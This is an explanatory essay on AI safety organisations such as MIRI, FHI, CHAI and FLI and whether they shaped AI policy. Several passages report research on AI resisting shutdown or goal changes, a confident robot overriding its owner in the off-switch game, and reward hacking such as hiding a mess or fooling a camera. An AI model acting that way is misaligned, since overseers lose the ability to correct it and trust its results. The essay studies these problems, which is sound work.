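# OpenAI and other AI safety organisations: what they set out to do about strong AI, and whether they influenced policy

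## What strong AI risk means, and how influence on policy can be judged

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. In the mid-2010s a few research institutes, some wealthy donors and one new laboratory, OpenAI, set out to reduce the danger they expected from it. They and the groups that followed them have since published research, circulated open letters, paid for fellowships and lobbied legislatures. Over the same years governments wrote reports about AI, opened offices for it and passed laws on it. It is hard to tell from the order of events alone how much credit the organisations deserve for what governments did.

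The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" differently in 1980, to mean the thesis that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. The policy debate does not depend on that thesis, because a machine that can design a pathogen or run a company raises the same practical worries with or without a mind.

Several terms overlap with strong AI. The most common is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's 2018 charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people in nearly every field. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, preferred "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least as large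 as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately kept the term loose enough that it might include a system that did scientific research superbly and little else. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, likewise held that AI could threaten human survival without ever reaching human-level general ability.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Present-day harms, also called near-term harms, come from systems already in use. They include biased decisions about jobs or loans, wrongful arrests after a false facial recognition match, surveillance, and unsafe products.

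Researchers disagree about whether "AI safety" should cover present-day harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it should cover every effort to prevent harm from AI, and they object that people in the field often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Critch and Krueger treat existential safety as a separate category but see connections between the two kinds of work. For example, a fix for self-driving cars might carry over to far more capable systems, or it might fail there after giving everyone false confidence. For judging influence, it is more useful to define an AI safety organisation narrowly, as a body whose stated purpose includes preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. If the label included everyone who works on any harm from AI, almost any AI law would count as a success for the field by definition.

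### The argument of 2014 and 2015

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did more than any other text to bring the argument to outsiders. The argument is that human-level AI is possible and may come within decades, that a capable system with the wrong goal is hard to correct, and that preparation takes years, so it should start before the danger is visible.

Few people in the debate denied that strong AI was possible. The human brain is a physical system that already does the work strong AI would do, and nobody has shown why only brains could do it. Karnofsky reported meeting very few people who thought transformative AI highly unlikely over the next few centuries.

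The evidence on timing was much thinner. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked AI experts when machines would reach human level. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) gives the median answers as a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Karnofsky thought most such answers were off the cuff, and he suspected that people who engage with these questions are unusually keen on the technology. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues approached 1,634 machine-learning researchers for a larger survey. Critch and Krueger quote its aggregate forecast of a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers within 45 years, and a 10% chance within nine. Respondents from Asia expected this in 30 years and North Americans in 74. Differences in technical knowledge can't easily explain so wide a gap, which suggests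 a good deal of guesswork.

Designers may give a system the wrong goal because they can seldom write down what they want, and instead reward something measurable that usually goes with it. A firm that rewards a system for closing customer complaints may find that the system closes them unanswered. With a weak system, somebody notices and changes the reward. But Bostrom argued that a sufficiently capable system, whatever its goal, has reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off or rewriting the goal, because doing so helps it reach that goal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, summarising the literature, add that the danger grows as systems become more agentic, pursuing longer-term goals without supervision. In 2014 all this was reasoning about hypothetical machines, because nobody had a system capable enough to test it on.

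If correction may fail once an AI system is strong, the safety research has to be done before then. Research is slow partly for administrative reasons, since universities take months to process a grant and longer to hire. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) assumed that researchers who won the Future of Life Institute's first grants in 2015 spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

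Sceptics at the time mostly disputed how soon strong AI would arrive. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that the problem might arise in hundreds or thousands of years, but denied that it was near enough for anyone to usefully prepare for it yet. Karnofsky found it plausible that some forms of advanced AI were that far off, but he could not find a systematic argument for the view. His own estimate was not much better supported. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and he said openly that the figure rested on undocumented conversations, above all with three young researchers who were his friends: Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic.

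Pueyo accepted that superintelligence might be coming. He objected instead that the people studying it treated the danger as a technical problem when it was a political one. In his thought experiment, engineers have solved alignment, and lightly regulated firms compete for growth. The machines do what the market rewards, and most people still end up worse off. Readers persuaded by this will want governments to change the rules under which firms compete, and won't expect much from alignment research alone.

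### Deep learning, and a very small field

Ng's position became harder to defend because of results from deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. Karnofsky's post lists the ones that had impressed researchers. In the ImageNet contest, programs label photographs, and a program errs when the right label is missing from its five best guesses. The best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. In 2012, when a deep network won, the rate fell by 9.4 percentage points, where a fall of about 3 had been normal. On a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, transcription error fell from roughly 24% with an older method in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional Go player in eight games out of ten in October 2015, and the following March it won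 four games out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

Programs had beaten people at single tasks before, including chess, but the new results came from one general method. In 2015 a single system learned to play many Atari video games at something like human level, without its designers tuning it for each game. If every human skill needs its own algorithm, strong AI requires thousands of separate inventions and Ng's estimate of centuries looks reasonable, but if a few broad methods cover most skills, strong AI could be close. Karnofsky thought the history of AI looked more like the first case and the recent results more like the second. He considered it a real possibility that deep learning plus one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope would be enough. He also granted that neither AI research nor neuroscience could yet settle the question, and that researchers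 had trouble combining deep learning with logical reasoning.

Very few people were working on the danger in the mid-2010s. AI Impacts put total spending on AI safety in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at two places, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. The total was about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some explicit programme. MIRI, the largest technical group, then had seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain perhaps one each. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* puts the US National Science Foundation's 2015 budget for information and intelligent systems at $194.6 million. That is about sixty times the safety spending for that year, though the budget covers more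 than AI.

These numbers are rough. The estimate for companies assumes a flat $300,000 per researcher, and the count covers a community that identified itself by its worry about superintelligence, leaving out engineers who worked on verifying or controlling software for other reasons. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a chronology on the forum LessWrong, shows the same pattern, with almost no entries before 2012 or 2013 and a burst from 2015 to 2017, but its compiler warns that the counts depend on what was easy to collect.

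### Five levels of influence

An organisation can be active, rich and well connected without changing any decisions. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, writing on environmental groups, note that studies have often confused influence with access, activities or resources. Dur et al. (2008) observe in *The Question of Interest Group Influence* that some researchers studied who gets to meet decision-makers instead of what came of the meetings. The money AI safety organisations spend and the meetings they hold likewise measure their effort rather than their influence.

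A better measure of influence is what changed in government. Jones and Villar (2008), in *Situating children in international development policy*, developed such a measure for research on child poverty, drawing on earlier work about international campaigns. Their five dimensions of impact also apply to AI, with small changes of wording.

| Level | What counts as evidence | Jones and Villar's dimension |
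|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials take up a subject they had ignored | Framing debates and the policy agenda |
| Wording | An official text contains the organisation's term, definition or promise | Discursive commitments |
| Institutions | A government sets up an office, a budget or a procedure | Procedural changes |
| Binding duties | A law obliges somebody to do something | Policy reform |
| Changed conduct | Developers or agencies act differently from before | Behavioural change |

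The levels run roughly from easiest to hardest to achieve, but influence doesn't always move through them in order. Private persuasion may lead a company to change its conduct when no law is planned, and a law that applies to every company may change nothing because they already did what it requires. Lobbyists can also influence a bill by keeping a clause out of it, which counts as much as getting one in but leaves less evidence.

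### Four checks on cause

A change at one of these levels does not show who caused it. In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, Betsill and Corell (2001) say that a group has had influence when it intentionally passes on information that alters negotiators' behaviour. The difficulty is in showing that the information altered their behaviour, and four checks help with this.

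Timing is the first thing to check because it is the easy part. An organisation can have influenced a decision only if it made its case before officials acted, but that order of events proves little by itself. *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy* (Tsui, Hearn and Young, 2014) gives the standard example of a legislator who votes a certain way after meeting an advocacy group. The meeting may have changed her vote, or she may have agreed to meet the group because she already shared its view.

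The next check is whether the idea can be traced from the organisation to the people who wrote the text. It is enough to find testimony, a shared draft, an adviser who moved from one to the other, or an unusual phrase that appears in both the organisation's writing and the text.

A policy change may also have other causes, such as an accident in the news, a foreign law or a large company that wanted the same rule. Causes can also combine, as in Tsui and colleagues' example of a gas leak and a lit cigarette, neither of which starts a fire alone. Similarly, a campaign and a scandal can together lead a legislature to act when neither would be enough alone.

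The hardest check is working out what would probably have happened anyway. Medical trials use a control group for this, but *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation*, by a researcher at the development institute IIED, points out that no one can find an identical policy process from which only the campaigner is missing. Evaluators can instead compare the outcome with earlier drafts of the same bill, similar places where nobody campaigned, or plans that officials announced beforehand. They call the systematic version of this process tracing. INTRAC's *Process Tracing* (2017) describes it as applying formal tests to the evidence for a suspected cause and also testing other explanations for the change.

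Even careful work of this kind rarely credits one organisation alone. Tsui and colleagues think sole credit may be provable on a niche issue with a small, distinct set of actors, but that elsewhere it makes more sense to ask what a group contributed. AI safety was such a niche in 2014, when two institutes did nearly all the work. It becomes harder to tell whose idea it was as more companies, officials and campaigners repeat it.

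An invented case illustrates these checks. In January, an institute publishes a paper with one proposal: developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, must report serious accidents to a regulator within 15 days. In September, a ministry publishes a long report on AI that includes one sentence about accident reporting and cites the paper in a footnote. A year later, the legislature passes a law with a 15-day deadline, a fine, and a definition of "serious accident" that follows the paper almost word for word.

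The footnote passes the checks on timing and channel, but it shows only that someone in the ministry had come across the paper. The ministry could easily cite forty other groups on the next page. No firm loses money over a footnote, so no firm fights it, and the next minister can forget it. It therefore counts as evidence of attention, or at most of influence on wording. The clause is stronger evidence because drafters had to pick one deadline and one definition out of many, and legislators had to hold to them against the companies that would bear the cost. The details also help identify the clause's source, since two drafters seldom arrive at the same definition by chance.

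Suppose a journalist finds a draft of the bill from the year before the paper. It already contains a duty to report, with a 30-day deadline that officials copied from aviation rules after a fatal accident. The institute can still claim credit for the definition and the shorter deadline, but the duty was already planned without it. If the big developers were also all reporting within ten days even before the law passed, the institute has helped to write a binding duty that has not yet changed anyone's conduct, though it may later keep a developer reporting that would otherwise have stopped.

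## The research institutes: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Cambridge centre and CHAI

Four institutes shaped early research on the dangers of strong AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, and Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened at Cambridge in 2012, and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. MIRI and CHAI worked mainly on how to build safe AI. FHI and CSER focused more on what governments and companies should do, although FHI also employed technical researchers.

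### MIRI and the theory of reliable agents

MIRI's founders at first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as they could, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, according to MIRI's strategy update of January 2024. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built a community of people interested in existential risk. Its main mathematical programme, agent foundations, began in 2013.

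MIRI announced that programme, along with six supporting papers, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set it out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that testing alone can't justify trusting a machine smarter than its testers, because it may find strategies that nobody thought to test for. They pointed to an experiment in which a search program had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed this solution.

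Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that described an ideal general reasoner, as Claude Shannon had described an ideal chess player in 1950. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position. Shannon's ideal player follows every line of play to its end and works backwards from the results. No computer can run that procedure in full, but it defines what programmers' shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that few others were studying and that people could not safely leave to a later AI system, since a system that might deceive its makers could not be relied on to make itself trustworthy.

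One of the problems was how a machine should work out what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose two programs each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Standard causal reasoning treats the other program's choice as fixed, so defecting always scores higher (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But if the programs are exact copies, they will make the same choice, so they can only score 3 each or 1 each, and the standard reasoning leads them to 1 each.

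It's easy to add a rule that identical copies move together. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the rule should do when the second program runs the same method in a different programming language, or matches the first only 98% of the time. They had no general answer. Mihály Bárász and colleagues had made some progress in 2014 with programs that read each other's code. These programs cooperate when they can prove enough about each other's behaviour, and a defector can't exploit them. One of Bárász's co-authors, Paul Christiano, later helped to develop a method that companies use to train chatbots.

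This work had little direct connection to deep learning. Engineers who train a neural network don't write down its decision procedure, so a theorem about the correct procedure doesn't help them much to check the network. Soares and Fallenstein had anticipated this objection, arguing that the problems would arise in almost any sufficiently advanced system, whether it was built in ten years or a hundred. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI despite strong reservations about the research.

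### CHAI and machines that are unsure what people want

CHAI's founder, Stuart Russell, co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and his colleagues came from established computer science and psychology departments. They proposed that designers should stop giving machines fixed goals. In their framework, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine are partners in a game. The person's preferences determine the score for both, but only the person knows them, so the machine has to infer them from what the person does.

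MIRI and CHAI both worked on the off switch, and their approaches show how their research differed. MIRI's version, the shutdown problem, starts from a machine with a definite goal. If a robot scores 10 points for finishing its work and none for being off, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. Adding 20 points for shutting down when someone presses the switch gives the robot a reason to press it itself. Soares and Fallenstein wanted preferences that would make the machine obey the switch without trying to cause or prevent its use, but they admitted that nobody had yet found a satisfactory formal account. Making the two scores equal removes both incentives, but it also leaves the robot with no reason to repair the switch if it breaks.

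Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at CHAI analysed their own version in 2017 as the "off-switch game". Suppose a household robot is considering whether to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 60% chance that its owner would be glad, which would be worth 10 points to her, and a 40% chance that she would be sorry, which would be worth minus 10. Throwing the papers out at once is worth 2 points on average (6 minus 4), and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot announces its plan and lets her switch it off, she allows it to proceed if she would be glad and stops it otherwise. That is worth 6 points on average, so the robot does best by letting her decide.

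The owner in this example never makes a mistake. Suppose she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, and the robot's confidence in its plan is *p*, with the same stakes of 10 points either way. Acting without asking her is then worth 20*p* − 10, and deferring to her is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that she is less likely to be wrong than the robot thinks its plan is. A robot that is 60% confident therefore defers to an owner who errs less than 40% of the time, while one that is 99% confident overrides any owner who errs more than 1% of the time.

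Soares and Fallenstein had raised a related objection two years before CHAI opened, that a machine that learns people's values would still have an incentive to resist changes to its method of learning them, even if that method was flawed. A robot that misreads its owner's hints may become 99% confident of something false, and then she cannot switch it off when she needs to. MIRI wanted a guarantee that would hold even if a machine's designers made mistakes. CHAI accepted a weaker result that other machine-learning researchers could test and extend, and its papers appeared at the field's main conferences.

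### From the institutes to commercial chatbots

Most academics avoided AI safety at first. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, as saying that until quite recently his colleagues considered the field "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. FHI staff published regularly at AI conferences, partly to answer practitioners who doubted that AI safety involved any real science.

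*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, did more to make the subject respectable. Its authors included Christiano and the three friends whose views Karnofsky had relied on, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt. They avoided superintelligence and wrote about accidents that an ordinary learning system might cause, such as a robot that cleans an office. They posed five problems:

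- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for a clean office by covering the mess so that its sensors can't detect it.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn a great deal from a little feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out new ways to clean, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
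- **Distributional shift:** habits that were safe in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Several of these resemble the institutes' earlier concerns. Reward hacking, for example, is close to a worry in MIRI's 2014 agenda, that a capable machine might seize control of the channel through which it observes its reward. MIRI saw a fair bit of overlap between the paper and its own agendas, but noted that their approaches differed. Christiano had earlier worked with MIRI's researchers, and plausibly passed on some of their ideas. But engineers had run into faulty reward functions long before, so the institutes have a better claim to having persuaded people that such faults would matter greatly in stronger systems than to having identified them.

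The following year Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Leike had earlier spent time at FHI. The researchers wanted to train a system to do tasks that are hard to define in code, and one of their tests was a backflip by a simulated figure. The figure first moved at random. A person watched two short clips of it and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. One network learned to predict these choices and scored movements accordingly, while the network controlling the figure practised movements that scored well. The person kept comparing new clips, which improved the scores. The figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

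The method had an obvious weakness, since the network learned to do whatever looked right to the person watching. In another test, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, and the people watching thought it had succeeded.

Later researchers applied the same cycle to language models. People compare written answers instead of video clips, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same kind of training for ChatGPT, which it released later that year. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the method now underlies every major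 large language model.

People in the field disagree about whether this helped safety. Critics say human feedback turned raw language models from awkward products into ones polite and useful enough to sell, which drew money and competitors into the race towards strong AI. They also doubt that it solves the problem it was developed to address, because people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. In 2024, MIRI described the alignment field as mostly working on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties". Christiano defended the work in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, arguing that researchers had to get simple methods working before they could study the harder problems, and that companies could have made usable chatbots by other means, such as training models to imitate good answers.

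The commercial benefit of human feedback is far easier to show than the reduction in catastrophic risk. It makes models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests, which is alignment in the everyday sense, but it has not been shown to let people control a system that understands its situation better than they do. Among the five levels of influence, it is still one of the clearest cases of changed conduct, because developers adopted a method that safety researchers had devised, and no government had to make them. Much of the credit belongs to OpenAI and DeepMind, which supplied the staff and computers for the work and had commercial reasons to use the method.

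### Oxford and Cambridge turn to governments

FHI began with a three-year grant from James Martin, a wealthy writer on technology, and at first worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. Its turn to AI was partly accidental. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) says that Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and that the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. The institute reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

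Its governance programme, which Allan Dafoe founded in 2017, started from the observation that a technical solution to alignment would be of little use unless developers adopted it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled a race in which each team can trade safety for speed, and may do so when the winner takes everything. Later work was closer to practical politics. In a 2018 report on Chinese AI, Jeffrey Ding corrected several common beliefs about competition between China and the United States. Another report that year, written with outside co-authors, examined how criminals and states might misuse AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", which would spread the benefits of advanced AI widely instead of leaving them to private firms.

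FHI's staff reached officials. Sandberg names eight people whom the British Parliament invited to present, including Bostrom, Dafoe and the philosopher Toby Ord. Dafoe also addressed a subcommittee of the European Parliament, and several junior researchers went on secondment to government. In 2021 FHI researchers helped write *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which a minister mentioned favourably in a speech. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* at the United Nations that year.

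Much of this record concerns other subjects. Some of the eight invited researchers worked on biological threats or employment, and Johnson's speech was mainly about climate change. The speeches show that the research got attention and, in one case, influenced the wording, but they did not oblige any AI developer to do anything. Sandberg, who worked at FHI from its early days almost to the end, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

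CSER set out to establish the study of extinction as an ordinary academic subject. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Rees sat in the House of Lords, which gave the centre direct access to Parliament. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator, became its first executive director, and Sandberg calls the two centres "sibling institutes". They often worked together. Shahar Avin of CSER co-wrote the 2018 report on misuse and led a design session at FHI for *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about rivalry over advanced AI. Haydn Belfield, also of CSER, co-wrote *Future Proof*. Because of this joint work, it is rarely possible to tell which centre first brought an idea to an official's attention.

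CSER outlived FHI, which Oxford closed on 16 April 2024. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and had been on poor terms with it for years. The institute wanted to hire quickly from many disciplines, and the faculty's procedures suited philosophers on conventional careers. FHI's staff invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took before they could spend one small grant that the university had already approved. In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded FHI £13.3 million, but much of it went unspent because the faculty restricted hiring. From 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising.

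The institute was also at fault. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Sandberg concedes that it neglected university politics. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom's management. Ough, whose magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy, notes that the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventionally academic body, survived in the same faculty. That makes it hard to blame the rules alone.

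Things got worse in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. That August, it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom says, and Oxford has not disputed, that the university later attributed FHI's closure to a lack of administrative capacity and denied that the email had played a part.

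By then much of FHI's policy work had left the university. The governance programme, FHI's largest team, became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It could hire and raise money freely as governments became interested in AI, while FHI shrank.

### MIRI gives up on a technical solution in time

MIRI's troubles were mostly with its research. In 2017 it shifted its main effort from agent foundations to a new programme that involved more engineering. Nate Soares reported in December 2020 that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. The institute spent the next two years looking for better plans and writing about its pessimism.

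In 2023 MIRI decided to put policy and public communication first. It said that GPT-4 was more capable than some of its staff had expected and that the public was more willing to listen. In *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking participants how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

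MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If that proved politically impossible, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. MIRI thought these efforts "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less promising. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

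Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at MIRI, did not agree with the change. In a note to the strategy update, she wrote that MIRI's advantage lay in technical work, and that presenting evidence to regulators, scientific advisers and decision-makers in the laboratories would achieve more than making philosophical arguments to the public. A reader commented that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with the same assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Another reader warned that if alignment research then appeared to make progress, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed to raise other concerns.

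Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to a general audience in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and certain kinds of research. In an interview for Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), Soares proposed that the United States and China treat advanced chips like nuclear material, with known locations and international monitoring. Much of the institute's research is now about governance. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists six papers for a workshop on technical AI governance at a leading machine-learning conference, alongside television clips and a new channel for AI news.

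MIRI now has politicians' attention, and its policy team comments on bills, but no government has adopted the halt it asks for. Its warnings spread in 2023, when people were also alarmed by ChatGPT, which had just shown millions what AI could do, and by the eminent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had begun to speak about extinction. MIRI itself calls their statements pivotal.

### Where the staff went

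Many of the people who worked at the institutes, or close to them, later took jobs at AI companies or in government, where they were closer to decisions about AI. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Dafoe joined Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, a member of FHI's governance programme in its first year, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI safety institute. Christiano left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. After FHI closed, Ord continued to work on AI governance elsewhere in Oxford.

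Companies drew researchers because they had the most capable models and far more computing power. They also had reasons to control what their researchers made public. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds, that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A safety researcher who joins a company may therefore gain influence over its models but lose some freedom to tell legislators about them.

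These careers are good evidence that the institutes had links to governments, but weaker evidence that those links changed policy, because an official who believes in existential risk still works for ministers with their own priorities. Governments also had little choice about whom to hire. AI safety was a very small field until recently, and few people without ties to these institutes or the laboratories would have been qualified to test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

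## Open letters, from the Future of Life Institute's in 2015 to the laboratory employees' in 2026

An open letter with famous signatories lets an institute with a dozen researchers reach more ministries and companies than it could lobby directly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has used open letters more than any other AI safety organisation. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, founded it in March 2014 with four others, including Jaan Tallinn, who had also co-founded CSER. By 2021 it had an endowment of $665.8 million.

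People who draft such letters must choose between making a stronger request and attracting more, or more prominent, signatories. The head of an AI company is unlikely to sign a demand to stop work, while a statement that everyone can sign may contain no request. Signing also requires little of the signatories, so a long list of names is weak evidence that anybody will act.

### Research money and principles

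In January 2015 FLI gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico and circulated a letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it. The request didn't require anyone to give anything up, and it was soon partly met. Musk gave FLI $10 million, and the institute awarded $7 million in grants to 37 projects in its first round. AI Impacts estimated that this was four times what the whole field had spent in 2014.

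The letter itself may have done little to bring in the money. Musk signed it, so he already agreed with it, and the organisers could have persuaded him in person. It probably helped researchers more, by showing them that eminent colleagues took the subject seriously when most academics avoided it.

FLI held a second conference in 2017 at Asilomar, California, and published 23 principles from the discussions. The signatories included the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The principles included cooperation between developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. California's legislature endorsed the principles by name in a 2018 resolution, so the source of its wording is clear, but the resolution was not binding. The principles may also have influenced those that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted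 in 2019, but this is harder to establish because many other bodies were publishing similar lists by then.

### The six-month pause

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI called on the major developers to agree to a verifiable six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, and to spend the time setting up a framework for safety. If they would not, FLI said, governments should impose a moratorium. In a passage of the letter that Longterm Wiki reproduces, FLI also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

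Musk, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the letter. But not every signatory wanted the pause. Bengio endorsed it at a press conference, whereas Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, said he did not think six months was the best idea. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, was worried mainly about AI-generated propaganda and thought the letter imperfect but right in spirit. The list of signatories therefore overstated support for the pause, which was the only request whose fulfilment anyone could check.

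No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk had predicted that the leading developers would ignore the warning, and he founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Late in 2024, Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* reported that the large technology companies, including Musk's, had "pressed forward" and spent tens of billions of dollars to avoid falling behind.

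FLI did gain attention. In October 2023 Senator Schumer invited it to give selected senators its views on regulation. But he invited others too, and after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 he would probably have held such meetings even without any letter. FLI's lobbying in Brussels over the text of a law was a separate effort.

Amodei did not pause Anthropic's work in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he had thought the idea "made little sense" at the time because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, so slowing down to work on their alignment seemed to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

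This objection is reasonable for technical research but not for the rest of FLI's proposal. The institute wanted developers to use the six months to agree on safety rules, and rivals can start negotiating rules, inspections and penalties however capable their models are. When Amodei came to support a coordinated slowdown three years later, the companies still had no agreed way to carry one out.

### Extinction in one sentence, and the charge of advertising

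In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers checked signatories by email and published the names of only the more prominent ones, because they thought a selective list would have more authority.

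Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, none of whom had paused when FLI asked. The statement contained no deadline and no particular measure, so the three executives could sign without changing anything at their companies, and nobody could say whether a signatory had complied. It got wide press coverage in the months before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park.

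Critics of the 2023 letters complained that they distracted from present-day harms and served as advertising, since an executive who warns that his product might end civilisation is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. The advertising charge fits Altman better than it fits Hinton, who had just left Google and said he wanted to speak freely, or Bengio, a university professor.

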